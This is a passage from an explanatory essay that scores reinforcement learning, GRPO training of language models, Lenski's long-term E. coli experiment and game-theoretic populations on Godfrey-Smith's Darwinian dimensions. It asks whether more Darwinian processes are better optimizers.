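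The fifty-fold difference shrinks as the action becomes more common. With the same learning rate, p takes about 4.6 units of time to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under the replicator equation and about 54 under the policy gradient, roughly 12 times as long.

This slowness matters most when the best action changes. In matching pennies, one player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the other. Hennes and colleagues had the opponent play heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time tails became the right choice, the policy gradient had made it rare. When they added a third action that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best single action grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the shortfall of an older algorithm called Hedge stayed constant. Hedge adds up each action's past payoffs and applies softmax to the totals. In this simple setting,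 it is the replicator equation in discrete steps.

Neural Replicator Dynamics removes the extra factor by changing one line of the program. It raises each logit by the action's payoff minus the average, without multiplying by the action's probability. In the two-action example, the gap between the logits then grows by (1 − p) + p, or 1, and p rises at the rate p(1 − p). Hennes and colleagues tested it on two simplified forms of poker and a bidding card game. It approached the equilibrium strategies faster than the ordinary policy gradient, including when they reversed the rewards partway through.

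The correction makes updates noisier if the program learns only from actions it has tried. A program that takes an action once in 100 times must make each update for it 100 times as large to get the right average. In the ordinary policy gradient, multiplying by the action's probability cancels this increase. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, showed that it doesn't cancel in Neural Replicator Dynamics.

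*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also finds that ordinary gradient ascent on softmax weights resembles the replicator equation but does not quite match it. Natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the logits, does match it. In Frank's terms, the two methods have the same force but different metrics.

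So, at least in the simplest setting, a programmer can make a learner follow the replicator equation exactly by editing one line. The edit doesn't make any act the offspring of another or add individuals to the program. Following the equation is therefore a poor test of whether a process is Darwinian.

### Groups of answers from a language model

Developers use policy gradients to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls group relative policy optimization (GRPO) the "workhorse" for improving their reasoning. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and scores each. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

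*Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) describe variants of the same method. Both variants limit how much one update can change the model, but only the first adds a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58. If six were right instead, each right answer's advantage would be only 0.58. The same answer has a smaller advantage when the other answers are better, and the advantages always sum to zero.

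This resembles a high α, but no answer displaces another as a parent of the next group, because the program discards all eight and samples the next group from the altered weights. Evolution strategies treat their samples the same way, but they get variation by adding noise to the weights, whereas GRPO gets it from the random choice of words.

If all the scores in a group are the same, nothing changes, as in a population without variation. *RePO* (2025) notes that the advantages are then zero, which is a particular problem when a task is too easy or too hard. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no right answer, and the model will learn nothing about the task from those groups.

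Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, make the most direct comparison with evolution. They sort a model's possible answers into kinds, or "modes", and describe training as a flow of probability between them, with the conclusion that GRPO "is like a natural selection". Their equation for right and wrong answers contains the same [p(1 − p)]² as the softmax policy gradient. (The factor of 2 is missing because they use one logit instead of two.)

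Dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of p(1 − p) for scores of 0 and 1, makes the rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. When only 1% of answers are right, this speeds up learning about tenfold. In the two-logit example, learning would be about five times slower than under the replicator equation, instead of fifty times slower.

The remaining difference affects which answers win. Suppose one correct method appears in 30% of answers and an equally good one in 10%. Under the replicator equation, both grow in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at three to one. Under the policy gradient, the logit of the common method rises three times as fast. Rad and colleagues show that in their model the correct method that starts out most common eventually takes over. Its advantage over the other correct method comes from already being more common, not from quality. This lowers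 S, because how common a method is depends on the other answers rather than on its own character.

Errors in grading lower S less than one might expect. Rad and colleagues take the share of right answers that a grader accepts and subtract the share of wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.7, and the model still learns, but more slowly. At zero, the model does not systematically improve or worsen, and below zero, wrong answers displace right ones. Experiments with a 3-billion-weight model on Python problems showed the predicted reversal. Luck in grading averages out over many answers, as it did among the As and Bs, but a grader that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones changes what selection favours.

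### What the process can originate

In Rad and colleagues' model, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability can never appear. They conclude that reinforcement learning can sharpen and reweight reasoning the trained model already has but can't reliably extend it. On this view, reinforcement learning explains how common each kind of reasoning becomes (a distribution explanation) but not how it first arose (an origin explanation).

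That conclusion depends on treating the kinds of answer as fixed. Suppose a solution needs two steps, each of which independently appears in 1% of answers, so both appear together in one in 10,000. If rewards on easier problems make the first step nearly universal, the combination appears in about one in 100. Training can then make a new solution much more likely before it has ever rewarded that solution, as shaping can with a rat. A model that treats each prompt separately omits this effect of easier problems on harder ones.

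Under GRPO, language-model answers also come closer to being parents than most acts do. GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every word in it, so if a correct answer contains an odd phrase, the update makes that phrase slightly more likely too. This passes the peculiarity on to later answers, as Godfrey-Smith's definition requires. But later answers reflect an enormous number of such updates, including some that made the phrase less likely, and none descends from any particular earlier answer.

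### Scoring the repertoire and the weights

We can treat either the repertoire of acts or the weights as the thing that evolves. The scores here are new, since no published source scores reinforcement learning in Godfrey-Smith's space. As with other forms of gradient descent, the weights can be scored only on C, because there is only one set of them.

| Dimension | Repertoire of acts or answers | Weights |
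|---|---|---|
| H | Low: kinds of act recur, but a single act has no offspring of its own | No value |
| V | High at first, then lower as one kind takes over | No value |
| α | Near 1 for answers to the same prompt, whose probabilities must sum to 1, and low between prompts | No value |
| C | Varies: a slightly harder press may earn slightly more, but one wrong step can ruin a proof | Fairly high: a small change usually alters the probabilities slightly |
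| S | Middling: rewards depend mainly on the answer, but already common kinds gain more | No value |

The repertoire is at best a marginal Darwinian population, because its heredity is doubtful. It is closest to the third type of search in Fernando and colleagues' ordering, where better candidates get more turns but nothing copies them. On the other reading, there is no population, and training a policy is as transformational as any other gradient descent.

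A small change to the procedure would alter the first score in the table. If the program kept its best answers and gave them back to the model to revise, as AlphaEvolve does with computer programs, each new answer would have an identifiable parent.

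## Whether a more Darwinian process is more of an optimizer

Giving a language model its best answers to revise would make the process more Darwinian, but wouldn't necessarily lead to better answers. People might expect it to because natural selection is the standard example of a process that produces good designs without a designer.

### Three senses of "optimizer"

In the weakest sense, an optimizer is a process that reliably raises some measure. In a stricter sense, it must do this by search, producing alternatives and keeping those that score better. The strictest sense also requires a representation of the goal, such as a traveller's idea of where she wants to be. None of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions measures representation, so a comparison with them needs only the first two senses.

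Writers differ in which sense they use. Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizers are optimizers in the strictest sense, because they represent an objective internally. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, is concerned with the weakest. He separates four things biologists may mean when they say that natural selection maximizes fitness:

| | Where a population stops | Which way it moves |
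|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | It settles only where mean fitness is at a peak | Selection pushes mean fitness up |
| Individual fitness | It settles only where every organism has the best of its available options | Selection pushes the population towards that point |

Even the weakest sense of "optimizer" requires us to choose a measure in advance. A burning candle reliably increases the amount of wax it has used up, but calling it an optimizer for that reason is uninformative. The usual measure for natural selection is the population's mean fitness, and for training a network it is the loss, which should go down.

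### The long-term *E. coli* experiment

The best evidence that a strongly Darwinian population can also be a strong optimizer comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988. He let one *E. coli* bacterium divide a few times and put the identical clones into 12 flasks (UT Austin, 2022). Every day since then, with few interruptions, someone has moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria grow a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until the glucose runs out. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations so that bacteria can later compete against their ancestors.

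No source here scores these populations in Godfrey-Smith's space, but they should be close to the paradigm corner. The bacteria copy their DNA accurately (H), mutation keeps supplying variation (V), and all the cells in a flask compete for the same glucose (α). Shaking the flasks gives the cells similar surroundings, so reproductive success depends mostly on each cell's own properties (S). C is harder to judge in advance, but the results suggest that small improvements remained available.

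A fitness of 1.7 in this experiment means that the evolved bacteria double 1.7 times while their ancestor, in the same flask, doubles once. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) compares two curves that an earlier study fitted to 50,000 generations of data. The first is 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431), where t is the number of generations, and it never exceeds about 1.70. The second is (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, which rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit.

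| Generation | Fitness on the curve with a ceiling | Fitness on the curve without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

To see which curve predicted better, Lenski and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. The other three, including one that had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the medium, no longer suited the test. Average fitness increased in all nine between generations 40,000 and 50,000, and again by generation 60,000. The total gain was 5.1%, compared with predictions of 1.3% from the curve with a ceiling and 3.9% from the other.

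Fitness gains were much larger early on. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection*, fitness rose in steps during roughly the first 2,000 generations because single mutations had large effects. Later mutations help less, partly because the same mutation tends to give a smaller advantage to bacteria that are already fitter. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* reports that most of the populations have now passed 80,000 generations.

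These bacteria are optimizers in both of the first two senses, since their fitness rises reliably and does so through competition among variants. However, the experiment did not directly compare more and less Darwinian populations. The closest comparison is between the three populations that had evolved much higher mutation rates, which lowers H and raises V, and the other six. Lenski and colleagues note that such high-mutation populations improved faster over the first 50,000 generations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the three gained about 6% on average and the other six about 5%, but the gains of two of the three were within the range of the other six. Because the mutators score higher on one dimension and lower on another, we can't say which group is more Darwinian.

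### What a fitness of 1.7 measures

Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows separately, despite their fitness of 1.7. This lower yield is linked to their larger cell size.

In one of her examples, a habitat holds two million individuals, half of an ancestral type and half of an evolved type with a 70% advantage. After they compete, there are 740,740 ancestral individuals and 1,259,260 evolved ones, or 1.7 times as many. Eventually the ancestral type disappears. From then on, each evolved individual leaves one surviving offspring on average, just as each ancestor did before the evolved type appeared, so the population's output hasn't changed even though its fitness relative to the ancestor has risen.

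The choice of fitness measure can change which of two mutants counts as fitter. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, compare fitness per growth cycle, which subtracts the ancestor's growth from the mutant's, with fitness per generation, which divides the mutant's growth by the ancestor's. Suppose one mutant doubles 5 times while the ancestor doubles 4 times, and another doubles 2.8 times while the ancestor doubles twice. The first mutant is fitter per growth cycle (1 against 0.8), but the second is fitter per generation (1.4 against 1.25).

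So the experiment is strong evidence that selection reliably improved performance against the ancestor in an environment that Lenski's team kept constant. It is much weaker evidence about fitness in populations generally, because members of a population often change the environment they compete in.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game for studying cooperation, two individuals each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose these payoffs are numbers of offspring, and that individuals meet at random and have offspring exactly like themselves. To make competition strong, suppose also that the habitat has a fixed number of places and a random sample of the offspring fills them.

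If p is the share of cooperators, a cooperator has 3p offspring on average and a defector has 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defectors therefore always do better. The population's mean fitness, before the random loss of surplus offspring, is 1 + 3p − p².

When 90% of the population are cooperators, cooperators average 2.7 offspring, defectors average 4.6, and the overall mean is 2.89. Cooperators therefore make up 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or 84%, of the next generation.

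| Generation | Cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |
| 10 | almost none | 1.00 |

Mean fitness falls in every generation towards 1, the lowest possible value in this game. Yet the population scores high on most of the dimensions (these scores are new). H is 1 because copying is perfect, and α is high because places are limited. S is high in the sense that matters for selection, because all individuals draw their partners from the same mix, so the difference in fitness between the types comes from how they behave. V is considerable at first and falls towards zero only as the defectors take over.

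C has no clear value with only two types, but it is high if each individual instead cooperates with its own probability x. When the population's average probability is q, an individual's expected payoff is 1 + 4q − x(1 + q), so small changes in x make small changes in fitness. If everyone cooperates 90% of the time, everyone gets 2.89. A mutant that cooperates 89% of the time gets 2.909, so its type spreads. But once everyone cooperates 89% of the time, they each get only 2.878. Each such step benefits the individuals that take it first but leaves the whole population slightly worse off once it has spread.

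Fitness falls because the success of each type depends on how common the other types are, which biologists call frequency dependence. None of the five dimensions measures this. Selection always moves the population uphill on the fitness landscape, but as the frequencies change, the landscape sinks faster than the population climbs.

The second row of Birch's table holds up better here. In a population of defectors, each individual does as well as it can given what the others do, since a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium. Birch notes that mean fitness is rarely at its maximum in such an equilibrium and is sometimes at its minimum. Individual fitness doesn't always improve steadily either. In a population playing rock-paper-scissors, each type can spread at the expense of the one before it without any lasting progress.

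### Moran's two interacting genes

Mean fitness can also fall when no individual's fitness depends on what the others do. Birch cites a 1964 model by P. A. P. Moran with two interacting genetic loci, or positions in the genome. Mean fitness decreases over time, and the population comes to rest far from any peak.

A simpler invented case shows how the genes of fit parents can produce less fit offspring. Each organism has one copy of each of two genes. Organisms with AB or ab have a fitness of 2, and those with Ab or aB have a fitness of 1. A population that is half AB and half ab has a mean fitness of 2. If the organisms mate at random and their offspring inherit the two genes independently, a quarter of the offspring are Ab or aB, and the mean falls to 1.75. Selection then removes some of these combinations, but further mating creates more than selection removed, and the mean falls again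 to about 1.68.

A defender of the link between Darwinism and optimization could reply that H is low in such cases, because offspring don't reliably inherit their parents' fitness even though they inherit each gene accurately. This is a fair reply to Moran, but it doesn't help with the prisoner's dilemma, where offspring inherit everything.

Birch also lists conditions under which mean fitness does rise reliably and is highest at the equilibrium where the population settles. They include a single locus, random mating, fitnesses that don't depend on frequency, and selection that acts only on survival. Real populations rarely meet all of them.

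### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Fisher's fundamental theorem appears to rule out such declines, as it did for exact copying in Harris's model of self-designing programs, where each program had a fixed fitness. The geneticist R. A. Fisher, who published the theorem in 1930, made a more general claim. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, quotes him as saying that any species' rate of increase in fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness, which Fisher compared to the second law of thermodynamics. Variance is never negative, so this claim implies that mean fitness never falls.

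Birch explains that Price rescued the theorem by reading it as a statement about part of the change in mean fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma with 90% cooperators, this part is the rise that would occur if cooperators still had 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6 in the next generation. It equals the variance in fitness, 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9² = 0.325, divided by the mean fitness of 2.89, which gives 0.112. But the fall in the proportion of cooperators lowers the offspring figures to 2.52 and 4.36, which takes 0.187 off the mean, so the total change is 0.112 − 0.187 = −0.075.

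Fisher called losses of this kind "deterioration of the environment". Kokko thinks the phrase misleads readers because it suggests bad weather or pollution, when it also covers the arrival of better competitors.

Biologists and philosophers still disagree about whether the positive part is the effect of natural selection. Grafen argues in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that it is, and that Fisher had a simple, robust intuition but explained it poorly. Birch disagrees because selection also causes the negative part when it makes cooperators rarer.

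In 2008, Okasha offered a compromise in which the theorem gives the change due to selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the mix of genotypes in the population. Birch replies that this reading is empty whenever selection changes that mix in a way that matters. In the example, defectors can't become more common while the mix of partners stays constant. Birch's objection seems right on the question of what selection optimizes, since no generation gets the extra 0.112. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* likewise concludes that the theorem makes selection an optimizing process only in a weak sense.

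Birch leaves open that selection sometimes maximizes fitness, and suggests looking for the particular conditions under which it does. If organisms in a population have nearly the best possible version of a trait, we can then infer that their ancestors probably met those conditions, and test the inference.

### Optimizing without a population

Gradient descent is the opposite case to the prisoner's dilemma. It has no population, so only C applies to it, yet it can lower a loss very effectively. In the earlier one-weight example, 100 steps of gradient descent ended far closer to the optimum than 100 generations of selection among clones.

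With small enough steps, gradient descent is an optimizer in the weakest sense, but it hardly counts as a search because it tries out no alternatives. The mutation program that Whitelam and colleagues studied does search, and neither process needs a population.

Gradient descent works so well partly because the loss function normally stays the same while the network changes. Suppose instead that two programs play the prisoner's dilemma, and each adjusts its own probability of cooperating to increase its own payoff. If the other program cooperates with probability y, the slope of the payoff is −(1 + y), which is always negative. Two programs that start by always cooperating will therefore end up always defecting, and each one's payoff will drop from 3 to 1. This result is as bad as the population's even though nothing reproduces, so the population's decline was not peculiar to Darwinian processes.

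### Three positions on the relation

The prisoner's dilemma and gradient descent are clear counterexamples to the view that a process is an optimizer to the degree that it is Darwinian. The view also requires a single scale of Darwinism, but the dimensions rank only some pairs of processes. The best argument for the view is Queller's point that selection no longer reliably leads to adaptation if H, C or S is zero. Adding copying to competition also greatly improved the results in Fernando and colleagues' robotics problem.

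In those two counterexamples, one process has high scores and a falling mean fitness, and the other has almost no scores and a falling loss, so neither Darwinism nor optimization guarantees the other. The second position, that the degree of Darwinism and the degree of optimization are independent, is stronger, and the breeder's equation is a counterexample to it. If two populations have the same fixed fitness landscape and undergo the same selection, the one with the higher heritability responds faster. The more Darwinian population is then also the better optimizer, because of its heredity.

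The third position is that C matters to any local search (a method that improves things by small steps), while α, reproduction and S matter only to Darwinian processes. The argument is that C is the only dimension that has a value for gradient descent, and that both selection and gradient descent can get stuck on rugged landscapes. α and reproduction also seem to matter only to Darwinian processes, since gradient descent works well without either.

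S is the counterexample. Suppose a program keeps a single setting, tries one alternative at a time, and switches if the alternative scores better. The current setting's true score is 10 and the alternative's is 11. If each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the better setting scores higher about 92% of the time. If the standard deviation is 5, it scores higher only about 56% of the time. S has no strict value here because nothing reproduces, but the program has the same problem as a population in which luck decides who has offspring.

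H has a similar counterpart in gradient descent, which must keep what it has found, like any search that accumulates improvements. The third position is therefore the most convincing if we redraw its line to separate features that help any local search from those specific to Darwinian ones. A smooth landscape, reliable scores and a way to retain improvements belong to the first group, and α and reproduction belong to the second. Even with all of these features, the chosen measure may fall if it depends on what other members of the population are doing.

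### Yudkowsky's demand for quantities

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised loose talk of evolution in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering Perry Metzger, who had claimed that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Metzger therefore expected natural selection to continue indefinitely. Yudkowsky objected that this reasoning is qualitative, and that the amount of selection is what matters.

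According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, the Price equation requires substantial variation in both a trait and fitness, and a substantial correlation between the two. For selection to have large cumulative effects, the correlation must also last for many generations, with faithful inheritance, new variation, and frequent births that make up a large part of the population.

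Suppose a trait of companies, such as efficiency, has a standard deviation of 10 units and a correlation of 0.5 with relative fitness. If relative fitness has a standard deviation of 0.1, the covariance between the two is 0.5 × 10 × 0.1, or 0.5 units. If new companies inherit only a tenth of their parents' advantage, the average rises by 0.05 units per generation, or half a unit in two centuries if a generation lasts 20 years.

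A bacterial population might have the same correlation and the same variation in the trait, but perfect inheritance and a standard deviation in fitness of 0.5. Its average would then rise by 2.5 units per generation, or 25 units in ten generations if the variation lasts. Ten generations take about a day and a half in Lenski's flasks. Both populations meet Lewontin's three conditions, so calling both "evolution" hides a very large difference in how fast they change.

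Yudkowsky also discusses a Foresight Institute proposal to encrypt the instructions that self-copying nanodevices would use, so that changing a single bit would scramble them completely. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this would make C close to zero. Copying errors would still happen, but almost none could be a slight improvement.

Yudkowsky's quantities overlap with Godfrey-Smith's five dimensions, especially H and V, but the number of generations is not among those dimensions. Two populations could have identical scores even if one had 10 generations to improve and the other had 80,000. Yudkowsky's demand for numbers is therefore a useful addition to the space. The essay's title overstates the case, because companies with weak inheritance could still be a minimal Darwinian population that evolves slowly. Large quantities don't guarantee improvement either. Mean fitness falls so fast in the prisoner's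 dilemma population because inheritance is perfect and the covariance between defection and fitness is large.

### Contests between agents

Biologists often discuss optimization as if genes or organisms were agents with goals. Because Godfrey-Smith's book criticises this habit, some readers thought he also objected to optimality and adaptation. He replies that he accepts both, and that he objects to the idea that evolution itself is a contest between agents that outlast individual bodies.

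Dennett defends talk of agents and regards the question "who benefits?" as central to all evolutionary thinking. He complains that Godfrey-Smith gives no examples of biologists misled by such talk, and that Godfrey-Smith uses it himself, as when he writes about the "reproductive interests" of a group's members. Godfrey-Smith admits this and one other case, but considers most of Dennett's examples ordinary descriptions of causes.

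Queller defends the metaphor of the gene as an agent on practical grounds. He asks whether selection will favour a gene that gives a full sibling one extra offspring and a half sibling three fewer. Full siblings share half their genes by descent and half siblings a quarter, so an imaginary gene that wants more copies of itself would calculate 1 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/4 = −1/4 and refuse. A full genetic model would take much longer. Queller accepts that the metaphor has limits, such as not helping with drift.

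Godfrey-Smith answers with a case from Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli in which looking for a selfish beneficiary gives the wrong result. Two genes, A and B, each make their carriers produce something that helps neighbours but harms the carrier. Carrying both is lethal. If carriers of A always meet carriers of B, and each loses 1 to give the other 3, each has a net gain of 2, while individuals with neither gene meet each other and gain nothing. Both genes spread, although neither ever helps another copy of itself. Godfrey-Smith thinks that calling A and B partners adds nothing to the fact that their carriers meet and help each other.

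The prisoner's dilemma gives some support to each side. If we imagine each individual choosing its best reply to the others, we correctly predict that defection will spread. If we imagine the population as an agent that wants high mean fitness, we predict the opposite. Thinking in terms of agents can therefore be a useful shortcut, but only if we choose the right agent. Godfrey-Smith concedes that judging the shortcut's practical value would take a thorough comparison of research that uses it with research that doesn't, which his book does not attempt.
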